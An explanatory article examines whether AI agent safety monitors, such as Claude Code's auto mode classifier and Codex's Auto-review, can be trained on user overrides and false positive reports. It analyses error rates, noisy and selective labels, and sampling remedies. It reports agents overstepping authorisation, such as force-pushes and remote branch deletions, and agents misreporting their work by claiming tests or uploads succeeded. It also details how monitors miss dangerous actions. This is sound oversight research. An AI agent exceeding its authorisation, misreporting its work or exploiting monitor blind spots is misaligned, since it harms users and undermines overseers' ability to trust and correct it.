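# Can AI agent safety monitors learn safely from user overrides and false positive reports?

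## How agent monitors work and how a user's decision becomes a training label

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by acting on a computer. The user asks for a result, such as a bug fix or a tidier code repository, and the model works towards it by running shell commands, editing files and calling web services. It chooses each action based on the results of earlier ones. Most actions are harmless, but an agent can also delete work that nobody has backed up or send a password to an outside server. Developers therefore add a monitor, which is a model or a set of rules that reviews the agent's actions and allows, blocks or flags them.

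Monitors make mistakes, and users notice the ones that hold up their work. A user who thinks a block was wrong can often override it, which lets the blocked action go ahead. The user may also be able to send the monitor's operator a false positive report, which says the block was a mistake. To train or tune a monitor, an operator needs labels, meaning verdicts of "safe" or "dangerous" on particular actions. Overrides and reports look like a cheap source of labels, because experts are expensive and users produce overrides in the course of their own work. Whether a monitor can learn from those decisions without becoming less safe depends a good deal on what a user can override and how widely each decision applies.

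### Two kinds of error

A monitor's false positive rate is the share of safe actions that it blocks. Its miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of dangerous actions that it allows.

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported false positive and miss rates for auto mode, the monitor in its coding agent Claude Code, from tests on three sets of actions. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees, the false positive rate was 0.4%, or roughly 40 wrongly blocked actions. On 52 real "overeager" actions, where the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised, the miss rate was 17%, or about nine actions. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, the miss rate was 5.7%.

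The 17% is the most informative of these figures but also the least certain. It is based on only 52 cases, so a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The 0.4% is based on far more data, though Anthropic does not explain how it determined which of the 10,000 actions were safe. All three figures come from an older configuration in which the monitor ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic now lists Claude Sonnet 5 as the default.

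Lowering the false positive rate tends to raise the miss rate, and the design of auto mode shows this tradeoff clearly. Its monitor, which Anthropic calls a classifier, works in two stages. The first stage answers only yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. On its own, it would block 8.5% of safe actions and miss 6.6% of overeager actions and 1.8% of data leaks. Only the actions it flags go to the second stage, where the same model reasons at length before deciding. This lowers the false positive rate to 0.4% but raises the miss rate to 17% for overeager actions and 5.7% for data leaks. The second stage therefore releases about one in nine of the overeager actions that the first stage caught. Anthropic presumably accepted this because few people would keep using a monitor that blocked one in twelve safe actions.

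In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. In one case, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the history of a shared branch. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier in the session. This matters for overrides because a monitor can apply a user's decision too broadly within a single conversation, before anyone has trained it on that decision.

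### One blocked action in Claude Code

In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the remote server, built a search pattern and issued a command to delete the ones that matched. The user may have meant only the copies on the local machine, and the deletion was irreversible.

In the current version of Claude Code, such a command passes through a fixed sequence of checks. Claude Code first applies any rules the user has written in advance. Read-only actions and edits to files in the working directory mostly run without review, and nearly everything else goes to the classifier. When Claude Code itself sends the request, the classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's earlier commands, but not the output of those commands. If the classifier blocks the deletion,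 the agent receives a reason, which in most sessions is just the name of the rule that matched, such as "Data Exfiltration". The agent is then supposed to look for a safer way to do the job.

A user who did want the remote branches deleted has three options. The quickest is to use the list of recent denials. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, the user marks the action there for a retry, and Claude Code sends the agent a message that it may try again. The user can also type an approval into the conversation, but it must name both the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" is not enough because it names no branch. The approval covers one action unless the user grants it as a standing permission. The classifier treats the approval as evidence and can still block the action. Some rules, which Anthropic labels "hard deny", block an action whatever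 the user has said. The third option is to leave auto mode and answer an ordinary permission prompt, which makes the user the reviewer again.

After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user directly. Approving the action turns auto mode back on. In an unattended run, the agent skips the blocked action and moves on to something else. Anthropic points users to the /feedback command to send it a report when a block seems clearly wrong.

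Interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and VS Code now start in auto mode, with a few exceptions, so many users encounter these blocks without having chosen auto mode.

### The same block in Codex

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can reach the network. Within those limits, it acts without review. Deleting branches on a remote server, for example, requires network access, which the default sandbox blocks, so Codex has to ask for approval. By default, the request goes to the user. Users of the ChatGPT desktop app can choose to enable Auto-review, which sends the request to a second agent instead.

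That reviewer receives a condensed transcript and the exact request, then grades the risk. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the policy denies critical-risk actions outright and allows high-risk actions only if the user has sufficiently authorised them and no deny rule matches. If the review process fails, the action does not run.

Denials are rare. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied seven. Codex then found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. In a separate test, the reviewer missed 9.7% of synthetic overeager actions. This figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 17% because the test cases differ in kind, and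 synthetic actions may well be easier to spot than real ones.

If the reviewer denies the branch deletion, Codex returns the rationale to the agent and instructs it not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the user can then run /approve, which lists up to ten recent denials, and pick one to approve. The approval covers one retry of that exact action in the same context. The reviewer also checks the retry, with a marker showing that the user approved it, and can deny it again if policy doesn't let users authorize that class of action. Three consecutive denials, or ten among the last 50 reviews in the same turn, interrupt the agent. The documentation doesn't mention a way to report a wrong denial.

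So both companies treat an override as permission that the reviewer takes into account in one case, not as a ruling that the block was an error.

OpenAI also runs a monitor that gives users fewer chances to override it. Its misalignment monitoring checks whether agents running on its Astra models are interpreting instructions properly when they handle sensitive data or make destructive changes. The monitor runs alongside the agent, so an action may finish before it is flagged, and stopping the conversation does not undo it. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, developers using the API have no general way to resume a conversation once the system has stopped it. According to OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, ChatGPT and Codex users can sometimes review the findings and let a paused chat continue, with the monitor still active. Where users don't have this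 option, there are no overrides to learn from. The flags are poor substitutes because, as OpenAI stresses, a flag calls for a review of the agent's work and does not establish that the agent did anything wrong.

### Five things an override can change

An override starts life as a log entry. Codex, for example, can export a record of each approval decision, including whether it came from a person or from a configuration file. Such a record contains no verdict on safety. To get a label out of it, somebody has to add a rule of translation, the obvious one being "if the user let a blocked action go ahead, mark the action safe". And then somebody has to decide what that label may alter. There are five possibilities, from narrow to wide:

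1. **This action.** The blocked command runs once and nothing else changes. This is the override path that both companies document.
2. **A user's rule.** The user's own settings change, so that similar actions pass in future. Claude Code users can add exceptions or list trusted servers. Codex users can write their own review policy or allow commands by their opening words.
3. **An organisation's policy.** An administrator changes the settings for everyone in a company.
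4. **The monitor's stored guidance.** The operator edits the text that the monitor consults at every decision, such as its built-in rules or a collection of past cases.
5. **The model's weights or its threshold, for everyone.** The operator retrains the monitor, altering the numerical parameters that produce its verdicts, or moves the score above which it blocks.

The companies describe the first three in some detail. Something like learning already happens at the level of the individual user. When auto mode has blocked several actions and the user has listed no trusted infrastructure, Claude Code shows a dialog titled "Teach auto mode about your environment?". If the user agrees, Claude Code drafts entries from the project's files and from the servers and commands in recent sessions. The user then accepts or discards the whole draft. Accepting it changes a page of plain text that the user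 can read and delete, but not the classifier's weights.

Even at this level, a permission can cover more than anyone intended. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users had allowed every command beginning with "python", which permits nearly anything. Anthropic suspends rules that broad whenever auto mode is on. OpenAI advises users who get too many reviews to add narrow exceptions to the sandbox rather than teach the reviewer to keep approving noisy requests.

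Codex and Claude Code differ in how they combine a user's rules with the organisation's. In Codex, an administrator's review policy takes precedence over a user's. OpenAI (2026) reports that when it runs Codex on its own staff's machines, it also sets requirements that users cannot override, but lets them approve a type of action for the length of a session. In Claude Code, the two sets of rules add together, and a developer's personal exception can cancel one of the organisation's softer block rules. An organisation that wants a block that developers cannot cancel has to use a "hard deny" rule or a separate deny setting that applies before the classifier runs.

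There is little public information about how users' decisions affect monitors beyond their own organisation. Both companies have stored guidance. OpenAI publishes the default Auto-review policy in Codex's open-source repository, and Anthropic adds to its built-in rules between releases. For example, a recent version of Claude Code began blocking links to public paste services when the link itself carries the content. But neither company says whether overrides or false positive reports prompted any changes to its guidance.

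Public documents also leave open whether Anthropic or OpenAI ever trains a monitor on users' overrides. Anthropic's *Data usage* states that a /feedback report sends the full conversation, including code, and that the company keeps it for five years and may use the feedback to improve its products and services. For business customers, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* states that if a customer explicitly reports feedback or a bug, the company may train its models on the chats and coding sessions concerned. The consumer edition comes closest to describing a monitor that learns from use. It states that Anthropic may use conversations flagged for safety review to train models for its Safeguards team, which enforces its usage policy. However, those flags concern misuse by people and are not users' complaints about a block. None of these terms mentions the auto mode classifier.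 Trębacz and colleagues list user overrides and added delay among the measures of friction that OpenAI tracks, but do not mention training the reviewer on overrides.

User decisions already serve as labels in testing. Anthropic drew its 52 overeager actions from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. OpenAI found that its reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved. A reviewer scores lower on this measure if it blocks a dangerous action that a user carelessly approved.

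### A running example

In a hypothetical example, an agent service handles 1,000,000 actions, of which 1,000 are dangerous. Its monitor catches 900 of the dangerous actions and wrongly blocks 4,995 safe ones.

| | Monitor blocks | Monitor allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Safe actions | 4,995 | 994,005 | 999,000 |
| Total | 5,895 | 994,105 | 1,000,000 |

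The miss rate is 10% and the false positive rate is 0.5%, which is respectable for a monitor of this kind. Yet of the 5,895 blocks that users run into, only 900 are correct, about 15%. The reason is that safe actions outnumber dangerous ones by 999 to 1, so that even a tiny error rate on the safe ones yields more blocks than the real dangers do. If r is the share of actions that are dangerous, m the miss rate and f the false positive rate, then

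share of blocks that are correct = r(1 − m) / [r(1 − m) + (1 − r)f]

which here is 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.004995), or 0.153. Auto mode's published rates of 17% and 0.4% would give much the same answer, about 17%, if one action in 1,000 were dangerous. The result is very sensitive to that last assumption. With one dangerous action in 100, the invented monitor would be right in about 65% of its blocks. Anthropic's test sets do not settle which figure is nearer the truth, because the company assembled the dangerous cases separately from the ordinary traffic.

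When only about 15% of blocks are correct, a user who assumes that any given block is a mistake will usually be right, and the operator has good reason to want corrections for the 4,995 mistaken blocks. But if the operator turns every override into the label "safe", any override of the 900 correct blocks adds an error to the training data. The log entry is the same in both cases, showing that the monitor blocked the action and the user allowed it.

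## What an override says about whether an action was safe

Users may override a block for at least four reasons: the monitor was wrong, they accept a real risk, they didn't read the prompt, or the action doesn't do what it appears to do. The block is a false positive only in the first case, but the override looks the same in all four.

### Four overrides of a coding agent

Suppose an agent tries to delete a folder named "build" and the monitor blocks the command as destructive. The folder holds only files that the project's tools regenerate on every run. The user overrides the block and loses nothing. The block was a false positive, so "safe" is the right label for the command.

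Suppose an agent tries to delete a customer database and the monitor blocks it. The user is retiring the database and has checked that no program still needs it, so they override the block. The monitor was still right to stop the deletion, because it is irreversible and nobody had told the agent to do it. The override supplied the missing permission. If the operator labels the command "safe" without recording that permission, the monitor learns that agents may delete customer databases without being asked.

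In the third case, the agent tries to run "git clean -fdx", which deletes every file that Git does not track, including a settings file that exists nowhere else. This is the fortieth interruption of the afternoon, and the user clicks "allow" without reading, so the click does not reflect any judgement of the action.

In the fourth case, a user reads the prompt carefully but still makes the wrong decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains, which might upload the user's passwords. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information a user needs may not be in the action at all.

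The last two cases are common in incident reports. Among 290 reports about agents and files, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found 105 in which user review contributed to the problem. In 80 of them, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to judge the action (some reports fall into both groups). Since the sample includes only incidents, these counts don't show how often ordinary overrides are careless.

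The second case, an authorised risk, also makes it unclear what the label should mean. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who decided on every action approved 40% of those seven. People who had first written their own standing rules approved 67% of the ones that reached them as prompts. Nearly everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and in the first group about a third let it read private messages. The prompts were in plain language, so presumably some people did want the actions they approved. Yan therefore scores whether the task called for an action separately from whether the user wanted it.

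An operator has to make the same distinction. If "dangerous" means "could do serious harm that the user has not authorised", an approval can change the correct label from that moment on. The user's click changed the database deletion from dangerous to permitted. A label is only usable if the operator stores it with the approval and everything else the monitor had access to at the time.

### How closely people read what they approve

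Most of the evidence on users' attention comes from permission prompts, which appear whether or not a monitor has flagged anything. An override comes after a monitor has flagged a specific action, so users may examine that action more closely than they would a permission prompt. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of the difference.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their care in such surveys, so the true figures are probably worse. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline, and that a system should not treat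 it as a lasting preference.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a more direct test. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ran. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

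The testers had approved 800 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked (about 85%) and caught only six of the 116 that it missed. If the testers had supplied the training labels, they would have contradicted the classifier mostly where it was right and corrected very few of its misses.

The 13.6% figure may not apply directly to real work. The testers were not in their own codebases and had nothing to lose, which probably made them careless. Each saw only one dangerous command, shown without any objection from a monitor. Anthropic doesn't say how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions, so the comparison leaves out false positives. Testers who reached 50 prompts may also have differed from those who finished sooner. Anthropic was also assessing its own product, in the announcement that made it the default. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is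 large enough that much of it would probably remain under a less favourable study design.

Anthropic compares this with figures from real use. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. Anthropic reads the 97% as a sign that many people click by reflex, which may be right, but the approval rate alone isn't enough to establish it. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who studies every prompt and refuses only the dangerous ones will approve 99.9%, and a user who never looks will approve 100%. The 39% is more informative because it shows that the same population does push back on questions it can judge. But it doesn't measure vigilance about danger, since people also reject plans that just aren't what they had in mind.

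*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve automatically more often but also interrupt agents more often. Experience therefore does not simply make people less watchful. An interruption takes some effort, so it may well be a more deliberate signal than an approval.

The quality of the labels also depends on how many actions the monitor sends for review. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a monitor that sends its reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500. The second reviewer is far more likely to approve a malicious request after seeing 300 or more harmless ones. A monitor with many false positives therefore gets more overrides to learn from, but each is weaker evidence that the action was safe.

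Expertise may not help much against deception. *Are You Sure?* (2026) reports a user study in which 75% of participants were confident they could notice problems with an AI agent, but only 24% noticed the security disclaimer at the start. Experts tended to check the quality of the agent's output while trusting how it had done the work. Operators who give more weight to senior engineers' overrides may therefore not get better labels.

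### Consent to which action?

Even an attentive user can give permission loosely, and the classifier can then take it to cover more than the user meant. Most of the misses in auto mode happened this way. According to Anthropic, the classifier finds something that resembles an approval but doesn't check whether it covers the damage the action could do. Anthropic already instructs it to treat whatever the agent decides on its own as unauthorised, and "can we fix this?" as a question rather than an order. Anthropic tried rewording these instructions further but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It also tried hiding the user's messages from the classifier. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

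An override has the same ambiguity. In an example adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The job could have belonged to somebody else. A user who overrides a block on that deletion may only be confirming that they want a job cancelled, without having checked whose job the agent picked. Training on such overrides would give the classifier more of the weak evidence that it already accepts too readily.

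OpenAI uses approvals for a more limited purpose. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex's reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that users approved. This is a reasonable measure of usability, because it shows how seldom the reviewer would block users who wanted to go ahead. It cannot measure safety, because a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%. The 0.9% that it denied may include both needless denials and correct ones, and the figure doesn't separate them. It also leaves out requests that users refused, so it doesn't show whether the reviewer would deny those too.

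Trębacz and colleagues test safety on separate, largely synthetic cases because ordinary internal traffic contains too few dangerous actions. They also say that one problem with manual approval is that users approve commands without understanding the consequences, so it would be odd to treat those approvals as proof that the commands were safe.

### What happened when experts checked doctors' overrides

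Researchers have studied this problem for longer in hospitals, where prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, excessive doses and dangerous drug combinations. Doctors override many of these warnings, and researchers have had experts review patients' records to judge whether each override was appropriate.

In the 23 studies reviewed in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020), experts judged anywhere from 29.4% to 100% of overrides appropriate. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* covers warnings about drugs that can be risky for people with weak kidneys, and only 85 of 289 overrides (29.4%) were judged appropriate. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers drug interaction warnings and drew its sample from the 62 prescribers who overrode the most. Even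 in this group, 68% of 496 overrides were appropriate, but many of the others put patients at risk of sharp falls in blood pressure or damage to the heart.

The closest match to a false positive report comes from *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides* (2018). Doctors in six intensive care units could choose "Inaccurate warning" as their reason for overriding an alert, and did so for only 268 of 26,501 overrides. Two reviewers examined the 93 of these cases that involved doses, allergies or drug interactions and found that the doctor was right in 61 (66%), including 40 of the 48 allergy cases but none of the 15 drug interaction cases.

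In all 15 of those, the doctor had called an accurate warning inaccurate. The study suggests that doctors may have discounted the warnings because intensive care patients are under close observation anyway. If so, they had accepted a risk but reported a software error. The menu did offer "Will monitor" and "Benefit outweighs risk", so giving doctors separate options doesn't guarantee that they will report the two cases separately. Separate options do help somewhat. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92% of interaction alerts. The two most common reasons, together about 60% of the total, were that the doctor would monitor the patient or adjust the dose as recommended, and a doctor who gives either reason accepts that the warning was sound.

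Frequent overrides can still help identify bad rules. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* examined 20 types of alert that doctors often overrode, and only 7.3% of those alerts were clinically relevant. But the kidney warnings above had a 78% override rate, and most of the sampled overrides were mistakes. An expert should review a rule that users keep overriding, but may conclude that the rule is fine.

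The comparison with coding agents is loose because doctors have professional training and legal responsibility, and the studies used different standards of "appropriate". The most transferable part is the method, in which someone other than the person who chose to override examines the case.

### The effect of false labels on training

Suppose users in the running example override 95% of the wrong blocks and 60% of the right ones. The operator labels every overridden action "safe" and every other blocked action "dangerous".

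| | Overridden, so labelled "safe" | Not overridden, so labelled "dangerous" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions | 540 | 360 | 900 |
| Safe actions | 4,745 | 250 | 4,995 |
| Total | 5,285 | 610 | 5,895 |

Of the 5,285 "safe" labels, 540 (10.2%) are false, which is a lower error rate than the doctors had in most of the samples above. Those 540 mislabeled actions make up 60% of all the dangerous actions in the data.

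To see what this does to a monitor, let p(x) be the true probability that a blocked action with features x is dangerous. Let r1 be the chance that a dangerous action gets the label "safe", here 0.60. Let r0 be the chance that a safe action gets the label "dangerous", here 0.05, perhaps because the agent found another route and the user never bothered to override. An action can receive the label "dangerous" in two ways. It is dangerous and the user leaves the block alone, which has probability (1 − r1)·p(x), or it is safe and the user leaves the block alone, which has probability r0·(1 − p(x)). Adding them gives

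P(label dangerous | x) = (1 − r1 − r0)·p(x) + r0

which here is 0.35·p(x) + 0.05. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, derive the same relation for classifiers in general.

A model that learns these labels perfectly will give a certainly safe action a score of 0.05 and a certainly dangerous one a score of 0.40. If the monitor blocks only actions that score above 0.5, it will block nothing. It would still match 90% of its training labels, so the operator might think the training had gone well. More overrides of the same kind would not help, because they would only bring the model's scores closer to these wrong values.

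A more cautious cut-off reduces the damage but does not remove it. If an operator wants to block every action with at least a 20% chance of being dangerous and sets the cut-off for these scores at 0.2, only actions with at least a 43% chance will be blocked.

The share of false labels matters less here than whether one class is mislabelled more often than the other. Natarajan and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in both classes at random in one test, and an ordinary classifier still reached 88.5% accuracy, against 90.8% with clean labels. When the error rates r1 and r0 are equal, the right cut-off stays at 0.5. But when users override most blocks, whether or not the blocks were right, nearly all the false labels mark unsafe actions as safe.

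### Correcting for known error rates

An operator who knows r1 and r0 can correct for this by moving the cut-off to (1 − r1 + r0)/2, here 0.225, which is the score that corresponds to a true probability of 0.5. With enough data, the monitor then makes the same decisions as one trained on true labels.

Natarajan and colleagues also show how to correct the training itself. A model learns by reducing a penalty for wrong predictions. Write D for the penalty a prediction would incur if the true label were "dangerous", and S for the penalty if it were "safe". The corrected penalties are

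for the label "dangerous": [(1 − r0)·D − r1·S] / (1 − r1 − r0) = 2.71·D − 1.71·S

for the label "safe": [(1 − r1)·S − r0·D] / (1 − r1 − r0) = 1.14·S − 0.14·D

A truly dangerous action gets the first label 40% of the time and the second 60%, so its average penalty is 1.00·D + 0.00·S, the same as with a correct label. *Cost-Sensitive Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2018) extends the approach to cases where one kind of error is worse than the other, as it is for a monitor.

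The correction needs more data. In the 2013 guarantee, the main error term grows by a factor of up to (1 + |r1 − r0|)/(1 − r1 − r0), about 4.4 here. That term typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so by this worst-case estimate, offsetting the increase takes about 20 times as many overrides. An operator with millions of users might collect that many.

The rates are harder to know, because different rates can produce the same number of overrides. The same 5,285 overrides could come from users who override every wrong block and only 32% of the right ones, or from users who override 88% of the wrong blocks and all of the right ones. Two thirds of the dangerous actions would stay blocked with the first group of users, and none would with the second.

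Natarajan and colleagues assume the rates are known in their proofs. In their experiments, they choose the values that best predict held-out noisy labels. That worked reasonably well in their tests, where neither rate exceeded 0.4. It would fail in the running example, because the monitor that best predicts users' overrides is the one that blocks nothing. *Convex and Non-convex Approaches for Statistical Inference with Class-Conditional Noisy Labels* (2019) warns that statistical estimates are fragile too, because they depend entirely on the assumed form of the model and slight departures from it can change them greatly.

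Natarajan and colleagues found their method fairly robust when they gave it the wrong error rates, but they tested this with equal error rates in both classes. When the rates differ between classes, a wrong estimate can undo the correction. If an operator believes that users override only 20% of correct blocks, but they actually override 60%, the operator will set the cut-off at 0.425. The highest possible score is 0.40, so the monitor again blocks nothing.

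There may also be no single rate. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts, and doctors were right about allergy alerts far more often than about interaction alerts. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) shows that the formula still holds when r1 and r0 vary from case to case, but the operator then needs the rates for each kind of case. Where the two add up to 1, the labels carry no information, and overrides may be close to that point. If users overrode 85% of correct blocks, the same rate at which Anthropic's testers approved commands that auto mode would have stopped, and r0 were 0.05, the sum would be 0.90 and the highest possible score 0.15.

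If users err at constant rates, a more dangerous action always scores higher, so an operator can ignore the exact scores and block the highest-scoring actions first. Menon and colleagues prove that the order also survives some kinds of varying noise, roughly those in which users err most on borderline cases and least on clear ones. Deception breaks that condition by making users err on clear cases. Suppose an expert would recognise a disguised upload of passwords as certainly dangerous, but users override 90% of the blocks on it. Its score will be 0.10, lower than the score of about 0.16 for an ordinary action with a 30% chance of being dangerous.

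The direct way to learn the rates is to have an independent reviewer judge a sample of blocks, as the hospital researchers did. To estimate r1 to within five percentage points, the reviewer needs about 370 dangerous actions. Only 15% of the blocked actions in the running example are dangerous, so the reviewer would have to examine about 2,400 blocks, and the estimate would only be an average across all kinds of action. The review would also give the operator about 2,400 labels that do not depend on what the user clicked.

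## Which cases get reported and which never receive a label

A reviewer who checks blocked actions can correct the labels that come from overrides, but learns nothing about the actions the monitor allowed. In the running example, the monitor allowed 994,105 actions, including all 100 misses. Operators mostly hear about an action when somebody is unhappy with the result, which happens far more often after a block than after a miss.

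### What users notice

When the monitor wrongly blocks an action, it holds up the user's work, so the user reacts within seconds. Correct blocks also hold up work, and users override 60% of them in the running example. If the user doesn't override a correct block, the harm never happens, so no outcome shows that the monitor was right. Users also have no reason to report actions that the monitor correctly allowed.

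When a monitor misses a harmful action, the result at first looks the same as when it correctly allows a safe one. Suppose an agent shares a script for debugging that contains a password. The agent finishes the task and the user is satisfied. If a stranger uses the password three weeks later, the user may never connect the two events. The harm can also fall on someone else, such as a colleague who loses work in a force-push and doesn't know that an agent did it or where to report it.

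Agents sometimes make misses harder to notice by misreporting their own work. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 22.6% of those episodes the agent had misreported its work, for example by claiming that tests or uploads had succeeded, and this figure excludes any misreporting that developers didn't notice.

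Suppose users notice and report 2 of the 100 misses in the running example.

| Outcome | Actions | What the operator receives |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong block | 4,995 | 4,745 overrides |
| Right block | 900 | 540 overrides |
| Right pass | 994,005 | Nothing |
| Miss | 100 | 2 missed-harm reports |

The operator receives 5,285 overrides and 2 missed-harm reports, or about 2,600 signals to allow something for every signal to block something.

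If the operator treats silence as approval and labels every allowed action that nobody complained about "safe", only 98 of the 994,103 labels (0.01%) are false, but those 98 cover nearly all the misses. The operator will also badly underestimate the miss rate, because counting only the reported misses gives 2 out of 902 dangerous actions, or 0.2%, when the true rate is 10%.

### Selective labels

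*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes the same gap in bail decisions. A court can learn whether defendants fail to return only after a judge releases them, so the defendants with known outcomes are not a random sample.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes what a model learns from such data. Y is the true label, X is the recorded features of a case, and D = 1 is a decision that lets somebody observe the label. The operator wants to know P(Y | X), but the model learns P(Y | X, D = 1). For a monitor trained on overrides, D = 1 means that the previous version blocked the action. If that version blocked uploads to unfamiliar servers and allowed uploads to GitHub, the next version could learn a lot about unfamiliar servers from the overrides, but nothing about a confidential file that an agent pushes to a public GitHub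 repository.

As a partial remedy, the same paper suggests copying human experts in cases where they all decide the same way. This makes sense if the experts are good. But in an agent service, the labels are missing because the monitor itself consistently allowed the actions, so copying its decisions would pass its misses on to the next version.

Selective labels distort testing too. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that evaluators collect their data under the decision system they hope to improve. An operator who compares two monitors on the 5,895 blocked actions can see which one blocks fewer safe actions, but not whether either would catch any of the 100 misses. Lakkaraju and colleagues get round this problem for judges with a method called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Lenient judges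 release people whom strict judges would have held, so their records contain outcomes that the strict judges' records lack. An operator that runs one monitor with one threshold for everybody lacks a more lenient monitor to use for this comparison.

Statisticians can correct for missing labels under certain conditions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) relies on two of them for exact estimates. The labels must be missing at random, meaning that among cases with the same recorded features, whether a label is missing does not depend on what it would have been. There must also be overlap, meaning that every kind of case has a real chance of receiving a label.

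Reports of missed harm meet neither condition. Users report an action because it did harm, so whether a case gets a label depends on what that label would be. A leak that nobody discovers has almost no chance of being reported. More reports of the same kind would not supply the missing cases, because they would also come from harms that are easy to notice.

### Learning from one side only

Long, Helmbold and Littlestone (2000) studied a simple model of this problem in *Apple tasting*. A 2023 paper of the same name, by Raman, Subedi and colleagues, describes the model as a learner that receives apples one at a time and decides whether to taste or discard each one. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but the learner finds out whether an apple is rotten only by tasting it. If it wrongly concludes that all green apples are rotten, it will discard every one of them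 and never discover its error.

The remedy is to taste some of the apples that the learner would otherwise discard, chosen at random. Suppose there are T apples and the learner tastes each intended discard with probability p. That adds at most pT unnecessary tastes. Each wrong idea about which apples to discard costs about 1/p good apples before a random taste exposes it. If the learner has to correct M such ideas, the extra mistakes come to at most about

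pT + M/p

This sum is smallest when p = √(M/T), where it equals 2√(TM). The guarantee that Raman and colleagues quote from the original work has the same term, plus the number of rotten apples the learner would taste by mistake even with full feedback.

An operator can apply this arithmetic to allowed actions, with an expert's inspection in place of the taste. Suppose the monitor misses one type of dangerous action, and a single labelled example would be enough to correct it. With a million actions, the best p is one in 1,000, which means 1,000 inspections in total and about 1,000 misses before an inspection finds the problem. But the formula gives a wasted inspection the same weight as a miss. If a miss is 100 times worse, the best p rises to 1%. The operator then needs 10,000 inspections, and the dangerous action still gets through about 100 times before an inspection finds it.

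*Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) used one of the original apple-tasting algorithms to train a classifier that predicts when a simple rule will disagree with an expert. Some actions were much more common than others, so the system ran a separate random check for each kind of action and sampled more heavily where the imbalance was large. An agent operator has the same reason to sample, for example, file deletions separately from network uploads.

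An operator with a log of past actions can also choose which ones to inspect first. Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026), in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, prove that with this freedom the number of mistakes can stay fixed for some kinds of rule, however long the log is. For other kinds, it still grows roughly with the square root of the log's length. This happens, for instance, when any one of an unlimited number of cases might be the only positive one, because inspecting the others gives no clue about it.

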